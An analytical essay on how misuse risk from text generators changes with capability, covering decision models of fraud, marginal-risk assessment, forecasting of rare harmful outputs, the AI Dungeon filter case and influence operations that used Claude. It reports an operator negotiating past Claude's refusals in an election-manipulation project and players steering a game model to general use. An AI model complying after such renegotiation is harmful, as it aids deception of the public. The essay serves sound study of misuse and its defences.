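# How the Risk of Misusing Text Generators Changes as They Become More Capable

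## Dual use and the claim that better text generators invite more abuse

A text generator is a language model used to produce prose. The model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word comes next. It writes sentences, and then whole documents, by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. The user steers it with a prompt, which is either a passage to continue or an instruction to carry out. An early example, OpenAI's GPT-2, drew wide attention in 2019, when the company released it in stages out of concern about misuse. Researchers had already begun to ask whether better text generators would lead to more abuse. Most who have written on the question expect so, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

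Many people use text generators through co-writing interfaces, in which a person and the program write one text together by suggestion, continuation, rewriting or chat. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 1,445 sessions in which 63 paid writers worked on stories and argumentative essays with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Each session opened with a short passage that set the topic. Writers could then type, request suggestions, accept or dismiss them, and edit any part of the text, in any order. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024), which reuses the data, reports that writers accepted 72.3% of the suggestions but still wrote 72.6% of the text themselves. Later tools, such as the one in *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), also take free-form instructions. A propagandist can work with a text generator in the same way as a novelist,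 by prompting it and then selecting and editing its drafts.

### Dual use when the outputs look alike

In export-control law, a dual-use item is one with both civil and military applications. A wider sense covers any technology that can serve good or bad purposes. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) object that this wider sense is far too broad. They point out that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest limiting the term to technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, and they think language models qualify.

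Language researchers also disagree about what "dual use" means. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, Emiel van Miltenburg (2025) adopts a definition that covers all unintended consequences of research that hurt people, and notes a narrower one that covers only intentional, harmful reuse. The narrower definition is the useful one for studying abuse. Under it, dual use means that the same function serves beneficial and harmful ends, and misuse means deliberately using a model to deceive, defraud or otherwise harm others. A chatbot that harms someone by mistakenly giving wrong medical advice has not been misused in this sense.

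It can be impossible to tell legitimate from malicious use by reading the text. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, makes this point. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up money or information, may say only that a project deadline is close and that the reader should open the attachment, as thousands of honest emails do every day. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write every email a fraudster could use would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

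Narayanan and Kapoor say disinformation works similarly, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading frame afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false material did.

Their argument has limits, some of which they state themselves. Sexual material involving children is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can sensibly refuse to produce it. The argument also applies best to a single request. A company that can look back over hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence to judge by, which is why safeguards (the measures that limit misuse) include monitoring and account bans as well as trained refusals. Still, it is hard to make a model better at ordinary prose, such as a polite reminder about a deadline, without also making it better at writing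 phishing emails.

### Capability, scale and post-training

"Better" can refer to several things, including capability and scale. Capability is how well a model performs tasks, whatever the source of the improvement. Scale, one such source, is the size of a model and the amount of computation used to train it. GPT-3, announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Google's PaLM, announced in 2022, has 540 billion and took about eight times as much computation to train. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) ranked the leading models of the time by training computation, which they used as a stand-in for capability.

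Model size has become a less reliable stand-in for capability because developers also improve models through post-training, the further training that follows the first broad pass over text and shapes how a model behaves and what it is good at. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a user who types "What is 15 times 37?" A model that has learned only to continue text may reply with another arithmetic question, since lists of exam questions are common in its training data. Training the same model to follow instructions makes the answer, 555, far more likely without making the model larger. By 2026, a growing part of the improvement in general-purpose AI came from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

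A recent experiment with fiction shows how far post-training can improve a model without making it larger. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, on 1,388 pairs of writing prompts and published short stories, with a stronger language model grading its drafts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it outside the developer's control. The training took about 48 hours on four processors and cost just under $500. Two readers, who did not know which model had written what, each scored 60 pieces of writing one at a time, and the researchers used the scores to work out match-ups between the models. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model won 67.5% of its match-ups with the original and 51.2% against a model from the same family three times its size, which is effectively a draw. The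 evaluation used only two readers and covered only stories. The training method also mattered a great deal, as the model's quality score dropped from 18.5 to −60.6 when the researchers simply trained it to imitate the same stories.

How an improvement is made affects who can obtain it for misuse. Training a very large model from scratch takes a company or a state, but a small fraud ring can post-train an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars if someone in it has the skill.

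### The claim in the literature on malicious use

The best-known early statement of the claim is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which predates GPT-2. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote it after a workshop in Oxford and looked about five years ahead, covering hacking and drones as much as propaganda. They argued that AI is dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is, because some tasks that require intelligence are harmful. They predicted that progress in AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of threats.

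Brundage and colleagues derived each prediction from general properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and software spreads easily, so more people can carry out a given attack. Copies of the system can run side by side, so existing attackers can attack more often. When attacks take less money and effort, attackers can also pursue targets that were not worth the trouble before. Brundage and colleagues add that an attacker who stays anonymous and never deals with the victim directly may be more willing to go ahead. New threats come from AI abilities that people mostly lack, such as convincingly imitating a stranger's voice.

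Spear phishing is the clearest example of how the character of threats could change. In spear phishing, the attacker researches the victim and writes a personal message. This works better than mass phishing but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between sending generic messages to many people and personal messages to a few. If a machine does the research and the writing, attackers largely no longer have to make that choice. Brundage and colleagues' whole forecast applies only "absent the development of adequate defenses", and they leave open who will have the advantage in the long run.

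Goldstein and colleagues, from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, applied similar reasoning to text alone. They studied influence operations, which are coordinated and deceptive efforts to change what a public believes or does. They drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts and grouped their predictions by actors, behaviours and content, three categories that disinformation researchers already used.

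They expected cheap text to draw in more propagandists and to favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. As an example of how few people it might take, they cited a researcher who in 2022 adapted a freely available model to the style of the message board 4chan and posted more than 30,000 of its messages there. They also expected larger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages, and new tactics such as chatbots that argue with one person at a time.

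On content, they predict that messages will become more persuasive and harder to discover. Investigators often find a campaign because its accounts post identical text or because someone took a shortcut. A front website run by Russian military intelligence was exposed after an editor noticed that its invented journalists were plagiarising one another. A generator that writes a new article each time removes the need to plagiarise.

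Goldstein and colleagues link these changes to specific improvements in the models. As models become more usable, propagandists need less technical skill. As they become more reliable, people have to check less of the output, and as they become more efficient, each text costs less to produce. Models might gain abilities useful for persuasion as a by-product of scale, or propagandists might train them for those abilities directly, using records of what people click on. Goldstein and colleagues are highly confident that language models will be useful for influence operations, but much less confident about how. They write that their projections are "not intended as explicit forecasts".

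It also gives two reasons why capability might matter less than one would expect. The first is that returns may diminish. If a campaign works by flooding distracted readers with short posts, and models can already write those, then a model that can also write good long essays adds little. The second is that somebody still has to decide to run the campaign, and norms sometimes keep people from doing things that would benefit them.

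The point about returns has grown stronger as models have improved. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) judges that existing models are "already capable enough to be useful to attackers". If so, the next model should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what older models, hired writers and other existing tools already allow. That risk may be close to zero for a fake product review but could be considerable for a month-long conversation with a fraud victim.

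### The claim among researchers who build writing tools

Researchers who work on text generation often repeat the claim that better text generators invite more abuse, usually in a sentence or two. The checklist attached to *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025), a paper on human creativity and AI, includes guidance that authors may legitimately point out that better generative models could be used for disinformation. The guidance lists gated release, in which developers control who gets a model, as a possible remedy. The paper's own entry names misuse and bias as risks in a single sentence. Interface designers have been slower to act on the concern. *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024) found that the systems it covered gave little or no warning that a request might amount to misuse.

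In October 2024, van Miltenburg sent a survey about misuse to the 400 to 500 people on the mailing list of the researchers' main professional group. Only 23 replied, too few to represent the field. They listed disinformation, impersonation, manipulation and academic cheating, and three mentioned scams or phishing. Two did not accept the premise. One saw no difference between text generation and any other technology open to malicious use, and the other called it "a ridiculous question", since a creative person could do harm with matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg agreed that anything can be misused, but replied that academics, who hold a privileged position, should consider how their work affects society.

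A stronger answer seems to be that the hammer comparison counters only the bare statement that text generators are dual-use, which is true of nearly everything. It doesn't address the claim that better generators invite more abuse, because hammers don't become much cheaper and more capable every year. The survey doesn't show whether that claim is true, because it covered which harms people knew of, not whether those harms grow as models improve.

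In the POLARIS ethics statement, Rajendhran and colleagues write that better small models could worsen "undisclosed and improper use of AI for writing" and overwhelm human authors with cheap text. They adopted a "cautious gated release" to avoid misuse, and also because they had trained on copyrighted commercial anthologies. They withheld their best model, which learned partly from human stories placed among its own drafts, and published a version trained without those stories. The published version scored 49.7 on their measure of story quality, compared with 52.1 for the withheld model and 18.5 for the original model. Most of the improvement is therefore public, along with a description of the method. Withholding the best model may well protect the writers in the anthologies, but it can do little to stop someone who wants to flood a market with stories.

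### What "more abuse" can mean

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the claim in its current form in September 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which introduces a set of cases chosen because they were notable or new, says that as models become more capable their risks "will increase, unless AI developers and society's defenders act". The condition, which is easily lost in retelling, makes this a prediction about whether defences will keep up with capability, much as Brundage and colleagues had framed it eight years earlier. It also makes the prediction hard to test, because if models improve and harm stays level, defenders may have succeeded or capability may never have mattered much.

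Anthropic measures a model's effect on an attacker as uplift, which is how much more the attacker achieves in speed, scale and depth with the model than without it. Uplift applies to one attacker at a time, but claims that abuse will grow are usually about a whole population of users. At that level, they can mean any of three things.

The claim that better text generators invite more abuse can mean three things. The first is that a larger share of users will misuse the tool. Brundage and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that anonymity and distance make people more willing to attack, and Goldstein and colleagues' remarks on norms are also relevant. The second is that total misuse will increase, which follows most directly from falling costs and is also the fear behind the POLARIS release. The third is that each misuse will do more harm, because the message is more persuasive,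 fits its target more closely or escapes notice for longer.

The share of users who misuse a text generator can fall while the number of abusers rises. Suppose a tool has one million users and one in 10,000 misuses it, which makes 100 abusers. If the tool improves and its users grow to ten million, of whom one in 50,000 misuses it, the share has fallen to a fifth of what it was but the number of abusers has doubled to 200. Whether the public is worse off depends on how much harm each abuser does. The damage may be smaller than before if the 200 send clumsy spam that filters catch, but it may be many times larger if a handful of them run patient, well-researched frauds.

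## How capability enters the probability of misuse

Capability affects misuse through the decisions of people who might attempt it and through how often their attempts work. Suppose someone is considering a fraud that would bring in V dollars if it succeeded. An attempt succeeds with probability s. It costs c in money and effort whether or not it succeeds, and it carries an expected penalty d, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. On the simplest account of such a decision, the person tries if

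sV > c + d.

Dividing both sides by s gives a threshold payoff of (c + d)/s. The people who try are those who stand to gain more than this threshold.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses the same kind of model for computer security. In it, an attacker's expected payoff is the probability of success times the value at stake, minus the cost of the attack, and attackers proceed only if this payoff is positive. The probability of success depends on how much the attacker and defender each spend, so an attacker who spends more can still lose money if the extra spending raises that probability too little.

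A better text generator can lower c, because drafting takes less time, and can raise s, because the message is more convincing. Safeguards work mainly through d, though having to get around a refusal also raises c. For someone who would never defraud anybody, c is in effect infinite, so a better generator does not make misuse more likely. The payoff need not be money either, but what a propagandist hopes to gain is harder to quantify.

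### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the payoffs to a group of potential fraudsters are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. At first an attempt costs $50, succeeds 10% of the time and carries no penalty, so the threshold payoff is $500 and half of the group try. A generator that halves the cost lowers the threshold to $250, so three quarters try. One that doubles the success rate has the same effect, and one that does both lowers the threshold to $125. If the authorities then impose an expected penalty of $75 (say, a 5% chance of losing $1,500), the threshold returns to $500.

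| Case | s | c | d | Threshold | Share who try | Successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $50 | $0 | $500 | 50% | 5 |
| Cost halved | 10% | $25 | $0 | $250 | 75% | 7.5 |
| Success doubled | 20% | $50 | $0 | $250 | 75% | 15 |
| Both | 20% | $25 | $0 | $125 | 87.5% | 17.5 |
| Both, with a penalty | 20% | $25 | $75 | $500 | 50% | 10 |

Halving the cost attracts as many people as doubling the success rate, but doubling the success rate produces twice as many successful frauds because each attempt is also more likely to work. For the same reason, when the penalty returns the number of attempts to its original level, there are still twice as many successful frauds as before.

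Each further improvement adds less. Halving the threshold from $500 to $250 adds 25 percentage points to the share who try, the next halving adds 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, because fewer people are left to join. There is also a limit to how far better writing can raise the success rate. Suppose that half of the messages get past the spam filter, that 40% of the people who read one believe it, and that half of those who believe it pay. Multiplying these gives the original 10%. A generator that doubles the share of readers who believe the message to 80% doubles s to 20%, but even if every reader believed it, s would reach only 25%. At a cost of $25, raising s from 20% to 25% raises the share who try from 87.5% to 90%.

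Improving a very poor tool can also have no effect on how many people try to misuse it. If an attempt costs $50 and works 1% of the time, the threshold is $5,000 and nobody in this group tries. Doubling the success rate lowers the threshold to $2,500, which is still more than anyone in the group stands to gain. The even spread of payoffs is a simplification too. If most potential fraudsters stand to gain less than $250, the first improvements draw in few people and later ones draw in more.

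The example leaves out how defenders respond. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for a software flaw as a contest in which the attacker gives up once the defender finds and repairs flaws fast enough. The defender must work faster when the target is more valuable or the attacker more productive, and can work more slowly when attacks are more expensive. As the defence improves, an attacker who has not yet given up may at first work harder, even though the chance of a break-in does not rise. The number of attempts can therefore rise while the public is getting safer.

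In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made a fuller version of this calculation for nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They compared a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI with one where they have unrestricted access to the best models of late 2025. Expected losses were higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

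These estimates are weak evidence about the size of the effect. For phishing, they came from a language model playing five kinds of security expert, with one human expert checking for implausible values. The researchers measured capability with two hacking tests, neither of which covers deceiving people. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and they predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

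### Marginal risk

Many people who might misuse a text generator already have another way of doing the same thing. Consider a person who has no such alternative and could gain $400 from a fraud. With the tools at the starting point of the example, this person would lose $10 per attempt on average, and so does not try. With a generator that halves the cost and doubles the success rate, an attempt earns $55 on average, so the person tries. Another person with the same possible payoff already pays a writer $25 a job for messages that work 20% of the time. The generator offers this person no advantage. If the writer charges $40 instead, the person switches to the generator and saves $15 a job, but commits the same fraud as before. An investigator would record a new case of AI misuse, although the number of frauds had not changed.

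*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, describes the existing defences against it, gathers evidence of how much risk the models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

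Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Two of the six concerned text. A 2023 study of spear phishing clearly defined the threat as unskilled attackers who leave the writing to a model, but did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Those protections work on phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. A 2023 study of influence operations showed that models make content cheaper to produce, but did not count the cost of distributing it, which includes maintaining fake profiles and avoiding moderation. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs more than writing.

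They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, since it may have set out to answer a different question. Using their method, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, where attackers and defenders had used similar tools for years. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because a model adapted to one person's likeness lets someone with no skill make images that used to take practice with photo-editing software.

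How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. An open-weight model may add a lot compared with web search but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a large total increase, because small increases that each look acceptable can compound over successive releases. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by a hypothetical 5%, the total would rise by 63%. Deciding whether to publish one more model therefore requires a different baseline from measuring how much risk the whole series has added.

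*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still fail to compare models with existing tools, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same complaint. They acknowledge that their own method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### Rates, totals and rare outputs

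Total misuse is the number of users multiplied by the rate of misuse, so ten times as many users at half the rate means five times as much misuse. A falling rate may be weak evidence that safeguards work, because a better tool attracts honest users, who lower the rate without preventing any misuse.

A harmful output that never appears in testing can appear often in use, because developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, while a popular model answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such outputs from small tests. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so every query has some probability of producing a harmful output, even if the model refuses on the first try. They call this the elicitation probability. Unlike a record of refusals, it shows how close the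 model came to failing.

The method relies on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with the score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score that one query in 10,000 or one in 100,000 would exceed. They then convert that score back into a probability, which is the elicitation probability to expect from the worst query in a deployment of 10,000 or 100,000 queries.

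The method was tested on several of Anthropic's models, using requests for dangerous technical information. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes tried, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

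Risk can also build up over many queries, even if none of them is especially likely to elicit a harmful output. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For example, if each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing at least one harmful output. A deployment of 100,000 queries has about a 63% chance, and a deployment of one million would almost certainly produce one.

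Jones and colleagues assumed that the queries in testing and in use are of the same kind, though they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how wrong the forecast can be when a small test misses a rare kind of query. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test then describes only the common prompts. On real user prompts to chatbots that were labeled "toxic", the forecast was too low for all eleven models Schwarzer and Niekum tried. They measured only a mild harm, the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, so the result is mainly evidence of a weakness in the forecast rather than of dangerous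 models.

Other researchers measure rare outputs more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. OpenAI has simulated deployment with realistic prompts, which works for common behaviours but, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), loses resolution for very rare ones. All of these methods estimate how often a model produces something harmful, not how many people set out to misuse it or what they do with the output.

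### Three stages of evidence

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a way to assess whether people are likely to misuse a particular system. Researchers first ask whether the system can do the harmful task at all, even once (plausibility), then how well it does the task (performance), and finally whether anyone actually uses it that way (observed use).

Plausibility testing usually means red-teaming, in which testers act as malicious users. They can do this fairly quickly and before release, but failing to get the harmful behaviour proves little, because a different prompt, extra tools or more training might have produced it. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that a system that comes close to doing the task counts as plausibly able to do it. In the decision model, a successful test shows only that s is above zero, and s may still be far too low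 for anyone to attempt the misuse.

Performance tests give better estimates of s and c. Goldstein and Sastry cite a field experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators' offices answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often. This suggests that someone could fake public opinion with such letters, but a propagandist would also want to know how much cheaper they were than the alternative. Following Kapoor and colleagues, Goldstein and Sastry reason that malicious actors are unlikely to choose a system that offers no improvement over other tools. Ethical concerns limit such experiments, because the most informative ones would involve giving a new system to real propagandists and watching what they did.

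Observed use is the only stage that reveals what real actors want and which penalties deter them. Analysts often guess wrongly about both. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing the source code of encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the problem turned out to be that criminals used encryption to hide from the police. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what the actor did with the system, who the actor was and how often it happened. The main weakness of this evidence is that many cases go undetected. If the undetected cases differ from the detected ones, collecting more detected cases can make the bias worse. People who ignored an earlier model may also start using its successor once it becomes useful to them.

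### Predicting what the next model can do

Estimates of s for a model that does not yet exist have to come from a forecast of its abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers can forecast a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, but cannot forecast its particular abilities well. Loss falls along a smooth curve as the model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it grow together, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than six billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time.

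Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's specific abilities to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and arithmetic is a tiny part of that text, so a model's arithmetic can change greatly while its loss barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues also point out that developers may not know what to test for. The company behind AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 solely for a fantasy role-playing game, but players found that they could steer it to any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3.

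Sudden gains in capability matter for misuse because people try only when success is likely enough to justify the cost. In the worked example, with a cost of $50 and no penalty, nobody tries when 1% of attempts succeed, but half of the group try when 10% do. If success depended on an ability that improved as abruptly as GPT-3's arithmetic did, a single new model could raise the share who try from none to half, and this change would have been hard to predict from the model's loss.

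Later work supports the distinction between loss and particular abilities. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, went up and down, got worse or followed no trend. Changing details of the test, such as the number of answer choices, could also make a predictable task unpredictable.

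However, sudden improvements may be easier to foresee than Ganguli and colleagues thought. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave small models part of the solution to each problem, so models that would otherwise have scored near zero got some answers right. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and giving more help had much the same effect as using a larger model. They used this pattern to predict how a large model would do without help. Across several families of models, their median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the standard method. In one case, they used small models to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation, and were within three points of the actual score, 25.9%.

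Van Adrichem and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and difficult exam questions, which have correct answers and worked solutions that can be revealed piece by piece. It is harder to see how the method would apply to keeping a fraud victim's trust for a month, because that task has no worked solution and success depends partly on the victim.

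## How a co-writing interface is abused by its user or its owner

The user of a co-writing interface can have it write text that deceives or harms someone else. The interface's owner controls what it suggests, and can use those suggestions to change the views of the people who write with it. A more capable text generator helps a malicious user in fairly obvious ways, but it is harder to say how much it helps a malicious owner, because the owner only needs the writer to take in a suggestion.

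### What each function gives a malicious writer

Wordcraft, an experimental text editor from Google, already had most of the functions that later tools offer. In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) gave it to 13 published writers, who had eight weeks to write a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The program could continue a story, expand on a selected phrase, suggest replacements for it or rewrite it as the user asked. It also took free-form instructions and had a chatbot. CoAuthor, the GPT-3 interface described earlier, offered only continuations.

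All of Wordcraft's functions used one language model, LaMDA. When a writer asked for more detail about a phrase, the program sent the model four examples of a short text with a detail added, followed by the writer's own story and phrase. For other functions, it sent the same model different examples, so a better model improves all of them. Removing a function from the menu does little to prevent misuse, because anyone who can prompt the model directly can write similar examples.

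A tool that continues text saves a malicious writer much of the work of composing. Someone producing fake reviews can type "The staff were" and pick a suggested ending. As models improve, they can write more before a person has to step in. In Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI, called GPT-3 noticeably more coherent than its predecessor, with a much larger memory. She still expected the best results to come from human editing.

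An interface that offers several suggestions lets one person say the same thing in many ways, which is useful to a propagandist whose fake accounts must not post identical text. Lee and colleagues ran CoAuthor with two levels of randomness in word choice. When the topic was technology and dating, the less random suggestions were nearly identical, repeating that it was now easier to meet people, while the more random ones made different points. Randomness is easy to turn up, but a weak model then tends to stop making sense, while a better one can vary its wording and stay on the subject.

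Rewriting changes a text's voice while keeping its content. Writers using Wordcraft asked for passages "to be spicy" or "to be more apocalyptic", and a propagandist can ask for a government statement to be rewritten in the voice of a worried parent. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to rewrite real news stories, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences.

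Older models were weak at writing in different voices. Writers in the Wordcraft study complained that LaMDA's suggestions were bland and lacked a distinctive voice. This weakness is a serious risk for someone using a model to pose as 50 different people, because all 50 may sound alike. Models that write in more distinctive voices, as the writers wanted, also help impersonators.

Translation has become one of the most useful functions for propaganda, though neither Wordcraft nor CoAuthor had a button for it. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A writer who does not know the language cannot check the draft, so reliability matters more for translation than for the other functions. Early models wrote best in English and a few other languages with plenty of training text, so further improvement probably matters most to people who target speakers of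 smaller languages.

The chat function handles requests that the other functions don't cover. Wordcraft's writers used the chatbot for research, for ideas and as a first reader. One asked for a good crime for a murder mystery, and another asked which paragraph of a draft was the most interesting. A fraudster impersonating a bank can similarly ask which sentence of a letter is least convincing. Useful answers require judgement as well as fluency, so better models have probably improved chat more than the other functions. Chat also lets a user negotiate after a refusal. According to Anthropic, when Claude refused parts of a project to manipulate elections in Malaysia, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

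### AI Dungeon and the filter of 2021

In AI Dungeon, the role-playing game mentioned earlier, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next, so playing it is a form of co-writing. Its developer, Latitude, had early access to GPT-3. In early 2021 it emerged that some players were using the game to write sexual stories about children.

Accounts differ over who noticed the problem first. Latitude writes in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, that it became aware of published stories of this kind and took the matter to OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which draws on reporting in Wired, says that a new monitoring system detected the problem and that OpenAI then asked Latitude to act immediately.

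Latitude had to choose quickly between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which it considered too strict for a game with sex and fantasy violence. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, it built its own and began testing it on 26 April without telling players. Players found out when the game began flagging more of their stories. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that week on the uproar and Latitude's admission that it had not announced the test.

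The first filter relied on a blocklist and flagged many innocent stories. Even players who accepted the rule had trouble writing, and an automatic system banned some of them by mistake. Players were also angry that moderators could read their private stories. Latitude says OpenAI's policy required this check.

The model sometimes generated the forbidden material when players had not asked for it, so some players lost their accounts over passages they had not written. Players found unsafe text in the data that Latitude had used to adapt GPT-3 to the game. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model, but then learned that OpenAI had trained the original GPT-3 on unsafe text too.

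In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' stories. It also agreed with OpenAI that when a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would switch to one of Latitude's own slower models so the player could continue. AI Dungeon's later guidebook describes a gentler system that generates several responses to each input, so that if one fails the filter, the player can receive another. Latitude no longer moderates unpublished single-player stories.

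According to Techdirt, the trouble started only when the game moved to GPT-3. This is weak evidence that the more capable model caused it, because OpenAI's monitoring was also new. Players may have written the same kind of story with the older model without anyone noticing, and none of these accounts gives a count from before and after the change. Even a count of flagged stories would have mixed deliberate misuse with the model's errors and the filter's false alarms.

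The case is better evidence of a mismatch between the generator and the filter. GPT-3 could write about almost anything a player brought up, while a blocklist only matches words. An adventure story can contain a child, a romance and a fight that are unrelated, and a blocklist can't be used to determine whether they are connected. Hardly anyone disputed that the game should refuse this material, but honest players suffered because the filter handled language so much worse than the model did.

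Two years later, a company that wanted no such filter could avoid OpenAI. Fortune described Chub, an uncensored role-play service that ran on Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Its user-made characters included children, according to Fortune. GPT-3 could already write such stories in 2021, so the main change was in who controlled the model.

### An editorial desk for Russian state media

Some misuse is much less visible because it looks like ordinary office work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned four accounts whose users were preparing material for Russian state media. The users worked within existing, professionally edited newsrooms and used Claude for a sub-editor's tasks, such as rewriting, translating and shortening.

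A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state news network, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition social media posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and at RIA Novosti, a state news agency. Other outlets repeated them, so that a single story seemed to have several independent sources. The same person also spread fabricated, defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

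A contractor used material from Telegram channels to write articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español, and also supplied content to a Telegram channel that posed as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet had Claude turn material from Russian newswires, the Defence Ministry and the foreign intelligence service into headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts.

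Anthropic could match only a few of these texts to published material. One Telegram post had about 2,000 views. RIA Novosti ran headlines that differed slightly from Claude's, and other pro-Kremlin publications picked up the article. Sputnik Africa's X account posted one text word for word, and at least one piece of the broadcast material went on air. Anthropic does not know what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude, so the 2,000 views cannot be used to estimate the total audience.

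Anthropic says the users produced as much as would normally take a team of trained editorial staff. That is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures for their output with and without Claude. Claude's marginal contribution to the risk was labour, since the outlets already had editors and an audience and would probably have published much the same propaganda without it, though perhaps less of it or later.

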